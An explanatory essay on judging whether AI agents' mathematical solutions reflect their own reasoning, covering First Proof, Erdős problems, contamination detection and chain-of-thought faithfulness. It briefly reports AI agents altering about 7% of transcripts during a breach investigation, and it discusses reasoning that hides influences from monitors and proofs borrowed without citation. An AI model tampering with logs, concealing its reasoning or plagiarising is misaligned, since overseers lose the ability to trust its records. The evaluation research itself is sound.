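First Proof is a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their research but not published. Its first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal test that followed in the spring. The test used ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with a human proof of at most eight pages.

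To keep the solutions out of the models, the organizers asked contributors not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except through a service that kept no data, because a company might otherwise store the conversation and train on it. They then tried each candidate problem on several models. They dropped two problems that experts had believed to be new, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because an AI search turned up a reference from which the answer followed quickly.

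Four systems attempted the ten problems, with 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself, and the other three were harnesses that academic teams had built around public models. About 30 expert referees graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for the whole set, and the most expensive harness cost about $4,800.

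None of the systems could have memorized a contributor's solution, but they could still borrow from published work. Problem 2, by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, resembled a problem about Möbius bands that he had already solved in print. All three systems that solved Problem 2 adapted the published proof. One submission followed the paper line by line in places, using its invented terms and the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

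The second half of the submission contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. Under the standard suggested above, an evaluator could credit the agent with that construction and with adapting the first half, but not with the idea behind the first half. The origin of borrowed material can also be hard to establish. The systems could download some papers during the run, so the labels may have come from a file or from the weights, and an evaluator could tell which only from the logs.

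Resemblance to earlier work does not prove that a system recalled it. On Problem 1, referees noted that two solutions used a technique from earlier papers by Turetsky without mentioning those papers. The referees thought it reasonably likely that the systems knew this work, partly because one paper's title shared keywords with the problem, but they could not be sure.

The most convincing case of original work was Problem 5, about the long-run behavior of a randomly disturbed equation. One harness produced a proof that all three referees called essentially flawless. It took a different route from the contributor's proof and established a somewhat stronger result along the way. Two of the other three systems used the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, and both failed on this problem. If the model had memorized a solution, one might expect more than one of these systems to produce it. This is only suggestive,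 because a model can recall something under one prompt and not under another.

Results were considerably better in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), published on October 14. Five systems attempted ten new problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, an academic harness, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36. The other systems solved four, three and none, and every problem had at least one correct solution. Humanize, which solved none, used Kimi K3, the only open-weight model in the batch. Jiang and colleagues caution against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

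Three of the five systems, including the two best, had web search on. That is acceptable for testing whether AI can solve new research problems, and the contributors' own solutions were not online. But to certify the reasoning under the model boundary, an evaluator would need to run the same problems with search off. The attribution scores suggest that borrowing is still hard to trace. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

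Unpublished problems also have practical drawbacks. Each batch requires mathematicians to give up results they could have published, and First Proof releases the problems, solutions and logs after grading, so it can't reuse a batch to test models trained later. Adamczewski and Bloom add that such problems are few, may be too easy for current systems, and need expert graders every time. They chose open problems instead. A model can't recall a complete solution to one of these unless a solution is already in print, as with the Erdős rediscoveries. With either kind of problem, a model could still have memorized all the ingredients of a solution and only had to combine them.

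### Searching the training data

Someone who has the training data can search it directly for the solution. Searching for exact wording is fast, but if the agent's proof is about Ana's acquaintances, the search would miss the same argument written about red and blue lines. Cooper and colleagues treat this as a choice of resolution, in which the searcher sets the passage length, how to measure the difference between passages, and the largest difference that still counts as a match. If no difference is allowed, the search finds only verbatim copies.

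In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrases and translations of test questions. It scored about as well on those tests as GPT-4, then the leading model. Checks for overlapping strings did not catch the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues then searched for passages with similar meanings and had a language model compare the candidates. In two public training sets, they found matches for 8% to 18% of HumanEval, a programming test. The models are old, but string matching still misses paraphrases.

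A search by meaning is harder to interpret than a search by wording. A looser standard for a match returns more passages that share only a topic with the solution, and someone has to read them. Even a perfect match shows only that the model could have memorized the solution, because models retain only part of their training data. If the search finds nothing, the key idea may still be in a paper on a different problem.

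### Membership tests

A membership test tries to tell from the model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. The test that Cooper and colleagues propose compares the text with controls, which are similar texts that the model cannot have seen:

1. Collect N controls with the same source, format and length as the suspect text, all written after training ended.
2. Give the model the beginning of each text and calculate the probability it assigns to the rest.
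3. Count the controls that score at least as high as the suspect text, add one, and divide by N + 1.

If an evaluator uses 99 recently written proofs and none scores as high as the textbook proof about Ana, the result is 1/100. An unseen proof of the same kind would score that high only 1% of the time, so the evaluator can reasonably conclude that the model has memorized the textbook version. If 14 controls score as high, the result is 15/100, and the evaluator should make no claim.

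The controls are essential because a test for memorization can succeed on text the model never saw. An earlier method looked for a short prompt that would make a model produce a given quotation, and treated success as a sign of memorization. It worked on Llama 2 13B with a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it worked equally well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after that model's training had ended.

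Good controls for a famous proof are hard to find. Newly written proofs tend to be about less familiar results, so their wording is less predictable, and the famous proof could stand out for that reason alone. A negative result is also weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the proof. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tested three open models and found that adding retrieved documents to the prompt suppressed some memorized passages and brought out others that the lead-in alone had missed. An agent's context window is full of such material, so during a run the agent may still reproduce a passage that a membership test missed.

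The test also covers only the text it examines, so a model that had memorized the key idea but not the wording would pass.

### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates which training documents affected an answer, whatever their wording. It uses the finished model, without retraining, to estimate how the answer's probability would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. Zhang and colleagues define a related quantity, *counterfactual influence*. It uses the same subtraction as before, but the models are trained with and without one text and their performance is measured on another. A developer could use it to estimate how much the 17-person proof helped with the six-person one.

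*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used influence functions to rank five million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents differed from question to question. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. They often showed how to carry out the procedure, for instance with a formula or code, and a document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others.

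The models seem to have stored a general method and applied it. An own-reasoning goal should allow this kind of learning, so the finding is encouraging, but it does not show that models always work this way. The questions were elementary, and not every line's slope has been published, whereas the full proof about Ana has. An answer could also have appeared outside the five million documents, which were a small part of the training data. Finally, influence functions are approximations, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found them fragile and computationally demanding.

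### What an outsider can use

Most evaluators don't have the training data or the means to retrain a model. They can still use several of these methods, which require different levels of access.

| Method | What the outsider needs | What a clear result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problem | An expert with an unpublished solution | The agent did not recall this solution | It may have recalled a close relative |
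| Newer problem | A reliable date for the end of training | The same | New problems can contain old ideas |
| Variant problems | Matched variants of new problems | The agent depends on recall for some part of its score | Failures have other causes |
| Asking for the text | Ordinary access to the model | The model can reproduce the passage | Failure to reproduce it means little |
| Membership test | Token probabilities, in practice usually an open model | The model memorized this text | Misses reworded copies and ideas |
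| Search of the published literature | A library and an expert reader | The solution, or its key idea, was available to learn | Doesn't show that the model learned it |

Usually only the developer can search a model's training data or compute influence functions. Outsiders can do both for models such as OLMo 2, whose weights and training data are public. For other models, an outsider can ask the developer to run the search and report the closest matches, although the developer has an interest in the result.

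An evaluator who can choose the problem should use an unpublished one, keep it off any service that stores conversations, and have an expert search the literature for related problems both before the run and after the agent produces a proof. If the problem has been in print for years, as the six-people problem has, an outsider cannot establish that the agent found the solution itself, but the evaluator can still test whether the agent understands it.

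## When combining known results counts as original problem solving

An agent that solves an unpublished problem usually does so by combining published ideas, as do most mathematicians. Even the argument about Ana just applies the pigeonhole principle and then checks two similar cases. Evaluators should separate the question of whether such a combination is the agent's own reasoning from the question of whether the solution is new to everyone else.

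### New to the world, or worked out by the agent

The two questions can have any combination of answers.

| | The agent did the reasoning | Someone or something else did the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| New to the world | An agent proves an open conjecture by an argument nobody had used on it | Under the model boundary, an agent passes on a SAT solver's verdict on an open problem |
| Already known | An agent works out a construction that a person posted online after the model's training ended | An agent reports a published solution |

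Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems provides several real examples. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, Sawhney typed it into ChatGPT, which replied with a reference to a published solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists other people's solutions to ten problems found in this way, the ones behind Kevin Weil's announcement, and other people's partial results for ten more.

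Problem 935 is the best-documented case of a known solution that an agent seems to have worked out itself. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia answered part of it in December 2025, and the developers at first listed the answer as new. Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction on the website's page for a related problem on November 20. The developers checked the agent's logs and found that it had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the training data. The agent therefore can't have copied van Doorn. But the developers describe the argument as standard among experts, so the model could have learned something very similar elsewhere.

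Terence Tao vouched that the AI systems had worked alone on Erdős Problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that some people had mistakenly thought the systems built on a person's mathematical observation, which would have made the new solution only partly the AI's.

The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990), where she called an idea *psychologically* creative if it is new to the person who has it, and *historically* creative if nobody has had it before. She also counted unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as a kind of creativity, so an idea can be creative even if all its parts are already known. An own-reasoning goal requires something close to psychological creativity. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman set the same standard for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026). An agent makes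 a discovery if it goes beyond its own starting knowledge, and a theorem is new to the agent if it could not easily prove the theorem from what it already knew.

This standard is harder to apply to a model than to a person. A student who proves a published theorem has probably worked it out herself, since she has read very little of the literature. A model's rediscovery is weaker evidence of reasoning because the proof may have been in its training data, unless the dates show that the model could not have seen the source, as they do for van Doorn's comment.

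### DeepMind's study of 700 open problems

Aletheia answered Problem 935 during a run from December 2 to 9, 2025, in which DeepMind gave the agent all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues published the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* in January 2026 and revised them in February. The agent writes a solution, checks it, and revises it until the solution passes or the attempts run out. It can search the web.

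The checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians set 12 of these aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. That left 13 correct answers to the intended questions, 6.5% of those graded and just under 2% of the 700 problems.

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 by what they could find in the literature:

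- Two were full solutions that appear to be new (Problems 652 and 1051).
- Two were new solutions to one part of a problem (654 and 1040).
- Four were rediscoveries, where the agent produced a solution and people later found one in the literature (397, 659, 935 and 1089).
- Five were literature finds, where the agent itself identified a published solution (333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105).

The number of new solutions, including partial ones, was once nine. It fell while the team searched the literature, again after outside experts read the solutions, and again after publication. Van Doorn's message about Problem 935 reduced it from five to four. None of these reductions came from a mathematical error. The team found it harder to find out whether a solution already existed than to check that it was correct, and describes its classification as an upper bound on novelty.

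Earlier solutions were hard to find partly because mathematicians did not always know they had solved an Erdős problem. Bannai and Bannai answered Problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Most of the solution to Problem 659 was in a 2014 blog post.

The team scanned Aletheia's logs of the rediscoveries for signs that it had taken the solution directly from the literature, and found none. The model could still have learned a solution in training and reproduced it without attribution, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They consider Problem 1089 a very likely case. The 1981 paper never appears in the logs, but its sequel appears many times.

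Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the agent in the study solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more. This count correctly separates new results from known ones, but it groups the four solutions the agent rediscovered with the five it found in the literature. Feng and colleagues give the earlier authors full credit for the rediscovered results but still list them separately, because rediscovering a solution is better evidence of what the agent can do than finding one in the literature.

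A later test supports keeping them apart. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, the system they had built Aletheia on, with the same base model and about twice the computing per problem. It solved eight: three of the four new results, all four rediscoveries, but only one of the five literature finds. The numbers are small, but Aletheia's harness seems to have helped mainly with finding published answers.

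### Three solutions in detail

In Problem 652, *n* points in the plane are ranked by how many different distances each one has to the others, from fewest to most. The question is whether the smallest possible number of distances for the *k*th point, as a multiple of √*n*, grows without limit as *k* increases.

Aletheia's proof takes the first *k* points and draws a circle around each one for every distance from it to another point. Each of the remaining points lies on *k* circles, one around each center. A 1998 theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir limits how often *n* points can lie on a given number of circles, so there must be many circles and therefore many distances.

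The hard part of the solution is in the theorem, and Feng and colleagues call the solution an immediate reduction to existing results. Aletheia had to see that it could turn distances into circles, pick a suitable theorem, and do about a page of counting. It also got the theorem's exponents wrong and cited a 1992 version that the team could not find. GPT-5.2 Pro independently solved the same problem using a more recent theorem, which is some evidence that the two systems did not recite the same memorized solution. An evaluator could fairly credit Aletheia with the reduction, but not with the insight behind the theorem.

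Problem 397 is about the numbers of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*, which are 2, 6, 20, 70, 252, 924 and so on. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many pairs of sets of these numbers that have the same product and no member in common. Aletheia answered no, with a formula that gives such a pair for every whole number from 3 upward. In the first example, the 3rd, 4th and 50th numbers have the same product as the 2nd, 6th and 49th. The products are equal because the 50th number is exactly 3.96 times the 49th, and 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 6 × 924 = 5,544.

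GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's AI system Aristotle later found the same examples. The question then turned out to be essentially identical to one in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team, and someone on the forum that hosts the test had called that problem "too easy".

The two systems may agree because both were trained on that forum page, or because this set of examples is the easiest to find. Aletheia's log isn't enough to tell which, so an evaluator should not certify that the agent found the solution itself, although it may have.

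The team found no earlier argument that the solution to Problem 1051 seemed to follow. The problem concerns increasing lists of whole numbers in which the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. If you multiply each number by the next and add up the reciprocals of these products, is the total always irrational?

Aletheia supposed that the total was a fraction with denominator *q*. Multiplying the part of the sum that starts at the *n*th term by *q* and by the first *n* numbers in the list must then give a positive whole number, which is at least 1. The agent then showed that the growth of the list would eventually force this quantity below 1, which is a contradiction.

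Using the tail of a sum this way is a classical idea, and earlier papers had proved closely related results. The agent still had to show that the numbers grow regularly enough for the idea to work, which takes up most of the proof. Four of five mathematicians accepted the first version, but the fifth rejected it because it justified an important step only by citing "standard comparison theorems". They never agreed, and the team published the proof from a later run instead. People working with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think later extended the result into a research paper.

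DeepMind's researchers rate such results on two scales. One measures autonomy, from primarily human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous AI work, and the other measures novelty, from negligible to a landmark breakthrough. On these scales, the solutions to Problems 652, 654, 1040 and 1051 are all autonomous, with minor novelty for 1051 and negligible novelty for the rest.

Neither scale measures the AI's own reasoning, though using both is better than using one. The autonomy scale compares the AI's contribution with that of the people on the project, so a proof the AI recited from a textbook could still count as autonomous.

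### The unit distance result

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a much more important conjecture, Problem 90 on Bloom's list. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* such pairs, and according to OpenAI, most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. For large *n*, that is far more than any square grid gives.

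According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model started from a grid in a higher dimension and flattened it onto the plane while keeping many of the equal distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one shot. People then improved the presentation with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

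This proof also combines known results. Alon and colleagues write that it depends crucially on ideas that can, at least in retrospect, be attributed to three earlier groups of mathematicians. One of its main ingredients, a construction from algebraic number theory called a Golod–Shafarevich tower, is not the novel part. Even Erdős's grid is a special case of the general method.

It combined pieces that were further apart than those in the solution to Problem 652. The tools came from a distant field, and according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied them to this problem before. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal. Within days, other mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems.

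The result also led to a good candidate for a case of a system rederiving a known solution. After the proof was public, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a harness that coordinates many agents, was tested on the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. If the model's training ended before May 20, it could not have memorized that proof. But the harness's developers knew the conjecture was false. If their prompt revealed this, it gave the system a valuable hint, because people who believed the conjecture had little reason to look for a counterexample.

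### From copying to recombination

Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, treat a problem's overlap with earlier work as a spectrum. At one end, the literature already contains the solution and the model reproduces it. Toward the other, the model applies or recombines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that placing a particular solution on this spectrum can be hard.

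The solutions to Problems 401, 728 and 729 fall somewhere in the middle. Kevin Barreto, a student who helped obtain them from GPT-5.2 Pro, stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments. The solutions appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who later explored the connection himself. A thorough search had found no earlier solution to Problem 728. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes that problem as open but minor, and says it was solved with known methods.

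Adamczewski and Bloom add that using only open problems, as they did in FrontierMath Erdős, prevents copying but does not guarantee significant new ideas. A small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. Bloom therefore favored problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. He thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to familiar techniques. He makes an exception for Problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields, and calls their solution a watershed.

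Repeated runs can help place a solution on the spectrum. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the benchmark's conjectures six times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. Its four proofs of another conjecture also seem to contain three. A single memorized solution would not easily explain this variety. When runs repeat the same argument, as in Astra's two disproofs of Problem 1, the model may have memorized it, or the problem may just have one natural approach.

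Reviewers also find more borrowing when they look for sources than when they rate overall novelty. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models, most of them proposals for new studies. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it, and the source papers' authors confirmed the matches. The documents did not credit these sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the borrowing. The models are old, so the rate may have changed, but the experiment suggests that evaluators should ask reviewers for the nearest source rather than whether the work seems new.

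### What patent law asks of a combination

Courts have long had to decide when a combination of known parts deserves credit. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a patent that combined an adjustable gas pedal with an electronic sensor, both of which already existed. The court held that the combination was obvious because a skilled designer would have had good reason to make it and could have predicted the result.

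The court also said that a combination is not obvious just because each part was already known. To show that it was obvious, someone has to identify a reason why a skilled person would have put the parts together, and judges have to guard against hindsight. They may also consider whether other people had tried and failed. These ideas fit the Erdős problems quite well. Many people had worked on the unit distance problem without finding the counterexample, so the combination was evidently not obvious. For Problem 1089, decades without a recognized solution are very weak evidence that the combination was not obvious, since hardly anyone may have tried.

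Patent law is much less helpful for deciding whether the reasoning was the agent's own. Under the US statute, how someone made an invention does not count against its patentability, so an invention found by lucky accident is treated the same as one that took years of careful thought. Who conceived the invention is a separate legal question.

### Four criteria for judging a combination

An evaluator can judge a combination of known results by four criteria, two mainly about novelty and two mainly about whether the reasoning was the agent's own.

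*Distance from the nearest source* is how much the closest published argument must change to become the agent's solution. If the distance is close to zero, as for Problem 397, the evaluator should not certify that the agent found the solution unless the dates rule out copying.

Judging *who chose the pieces* requires checking the run and the training data. The agent gets less credit if a prompt, a skill document, a web page or a person suggested combining those results. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 205 resembles an informal argument that van Doorn had posted on the problem's page, so if the model had seen the post, much of the choice was van Doorn's.

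*The work needed to join the pieces* is the reasoning that remains once someone has the right pieces. An evaluator can estimate it by giving the pieces to a fresh copy of the model, or to a graduate student, and seeing how much work remains. For Problem 652, a page of counting was enough to join them.

Expert surprise is evidence that the combination was not obvious. One example is Problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. Tao explains in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. The model used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this type of question.

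Surprise is the least reliable of the four. According to Tao, people had made "a slight wrong turn at move one", and the problem may have been easier than it looked. Experts can also be surprised because they don't know the literature. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced that an AI had solved Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

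The table applies the criteria to five solutions. As far as anyone has reported, the agent chose which known results to combine in each case, apart from whatever it remembered.

| Problem | Nearest source | Who chose the pieces | Work needed to join them | Expert surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 397 | Nearly identical test question from 2012 | Unclear, since the model may have remembered the question | Little or none if it did | Low |
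| 652 | The theorem that does the hard part | The agent | About a page | Low |
| 1051 | Related results and a classical method | The agent | Most of the proof | Moderate |
| 1196 | A known formula from related areas | The agent | Substantial, and experts later shortened it | High |
| 90 (unit distance) | Several results from a distant field | The agent | Very large | Very high |

Experts disagree about how much credit such combinations deserve. In February 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that certain corners of the internet had vastly overhyped every individual result. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland called it a mistake to dismiss the models as "just a search engine", because one had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. DeepMind researchers wrote that month that AI successes seemed to come from clever technical manipulation or vast knowledge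 retrieval rather than genuine creativity, though they acknowledged that creativity is subjective. After the unit distance result, Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quoted Litt calling it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself.

Much of this disagreement is about how important the results are, which someone evaluating an agent's own reasoning can leave to mathematicians. Certification depends on whether choosing the right known theorem counts as solving the problem. A strict judge would want a new idea from the agent, while a more generous one would accept a good choice of theorem and a correct argument. Both could agree on the narrower claim that the agent reduced Problem 652 to a published theorem.

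## Reading logs, written reasoning and internal activity

To certify even that much, an evaluator has to know how the agent chose the theorem, which requires a record of the run. The tool log lists what the agent sent to programs, websites and other agents, and what came back. The written reasoning gives a path from the problem to the answer, though the model may not have followed that path. Internal activity, meaning the numbers a network computes as it processes each token, may reveal an intermediate result that the model never wrote down. Evaluators can usually get the tool log and often the written reasoning, but only the developer can measure the internal activity of a model whose weights are private.

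### What crossed the boundary

If a complete tool log for the six-people problem contains no outside calls, the agent did not download the proof during the run. It may still have recited a proof from memory, which DeepMind's log check did not rule out either.

A list of calls can also miss text that the harness adds without a call, such as a skill document or a summary of earlier work. The most useful log is therefore a copy of everything that entered the context window, in order.

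The agent must not be able to edit this copy. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) describes an investigation into a security breach by AI agents. The investigators found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed in the investigation.

### Whether an agent acts on what it writes

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) tested how much an agent's actions depend on its written reasoning, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching a locked one. It saw the state of every lock at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program flipped the lock on one file and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked. The full history stayed in the context window, so the agent could always work out the current state of each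 lock from its starting state and the announced flips.

Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a log file when it did not write out its reasoning. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the researchers kept in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Keeping earlier reasoning made little difference as long as the agent reasoned before each command, but in episodes twice as long it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

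Old notes could also mislead the agent. In 75 saved cases, it had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before an announced change locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the researchers kept its notes and in 10 when they removed them. With the notes kept, fresh reasoning reduced the number from 31 to 21.

The benefit came from the content of the reasoning. A row of dots as long as the model's own text did not reduce violations. On a set of saved decisions, an accurate table of every file's lock and location lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%.

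Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history. With reasoning from the locked history, neither model moved the locked file. With reasoning from the unlocked history, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, almost the same counts as when the file really was unlocked. The agents acted on the reasoning they were given even though the history contradicted it. When the lock had changed once since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

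This is good evidence for counting written reasoning as part of the agent, as all four boundaries do. Replacing the text changed the action, so the text influenced the decision rather than just describing one the model had already made. For the same reason, anyone else who writes into that text does some of the agent's thinking. An evaluator should confirm that the model generated all of its written reasoning, with nothing inserted by the harness or pasted from a subagent's report.

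The swaps do not show how a model reaches the conclusions it writes down. An agent might act on a recited plan as readily as on one it worked out. The task was also much simpler than a research problem, and both models came from one developer.

### Whether the text leaves something out

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A common test is to add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. Those models are now old, and the rate may have improved, since *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others.

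A hint resembles a memorized answer, because in both cases the model has the answer before it starts and can write a derivation that leads there. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts that Anthropic researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it had made up a plausible derivation for an answer it had been given. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a more general result by Mirtaheri and Belkin. A classifier could predict whether a model would use a hint from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The classifier did this as well as a language model that read the entire text afterward.

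*One Faithful Pass* concludes that written reasoning was only ever a verbal product of the models' own reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because the Qwen agents changed their actions when someone changed the text. How much a model relies on its written reasoning seems to depend on the task.

Jia and Mu measured this by altering one step in a correct solution, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. The small model Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general exam questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. They call the reasoning on easy tasks "decorative". These figures are not fully comparable because the researchers altered numbers in the mathematics solutions and sentences in the others. But when they also altered numbers in solutions to hard arithmetic problems, the rate was 64.5%.

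A right answer after an altered step is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake. Jia and Mu had a language model sort these cases, and the share it classified as ignoring the altered step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded its instructions. Similarly, if an evaluator changed "at least three know Ana" to "at least two" in a saved run, an agent that still finished the proof correctly might understand the argument or might be reciting it.

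### When the task is too hard to do without writing

Defenders of written reasoning reply that these failures come mostly from easy tasks. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model cannot solve a problem without writing, it cannot have reached the answer beforehand, so the text can't be a justification produced afterward. They concluded that a reader can monitor the reasoning in such cases.

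Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that written reasoning can omit influences on a model's answer even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. They gave models difficult cases of thyroid disease and kept those in which the model reached the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without written reasoning. They then compared how often the model succeeded with and without a given fact about the patient. If a model is right in 50% of attempts when it knows the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on that fact. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

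Bürger and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a model may need to write out one part of a task while another factor affects the answer in a single unwritten step. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values in writing and then account for the patient's age in one step, without writing anything. They expect the text to reveal a factor reliably only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, but they have not yet tested this.

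A long proof may take pages of written casework, but its key idea often fits in a sentence. A model could recall an idea such as "pick one person and look at the larger group" in one step and then need written reasoning to work through the cases. The difficulty of the task is evidence that the model did not have the whole solution ready, but it doesn't show where the key idea came from.

An evaluator can check how much a model needs to write by switching off its written reasoning and asking for the proof several times. If the model writes a correct proof at once, it has either memorized the proof or can easily solve the problem without written reasoning. In both cases, the reasoning it wrote in the original run is weak evidence of how it reached the proof. Bürger and colleagues' method can estimate how many answers in a group depended on a given factor, but it cannot tell whether a particular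 answer did, and an evaluator usually has to certify a particular answer.

The defense also gets weaker as models solve more problems without putting their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

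### Computation and recall inside the network

A model processes each token in a series of stages called layers. If it works out an answer in two steps without writing them down, the result of the first step should be present in some middle layer, and changing that result should change the answer. If the model has stored the answer, it doesn't need the intermediate result.

Anthropic researchers tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over a thousand passages, makes the model more likely to write that word now or later. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor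 the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, because the pattern for "spider" might have worked only because it contained some trace of "8". Swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it had the number.

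In an arithmetic example with two hidden steps, Opus 4.5 correctly answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" with 49. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top of its ranking at successively later layers.

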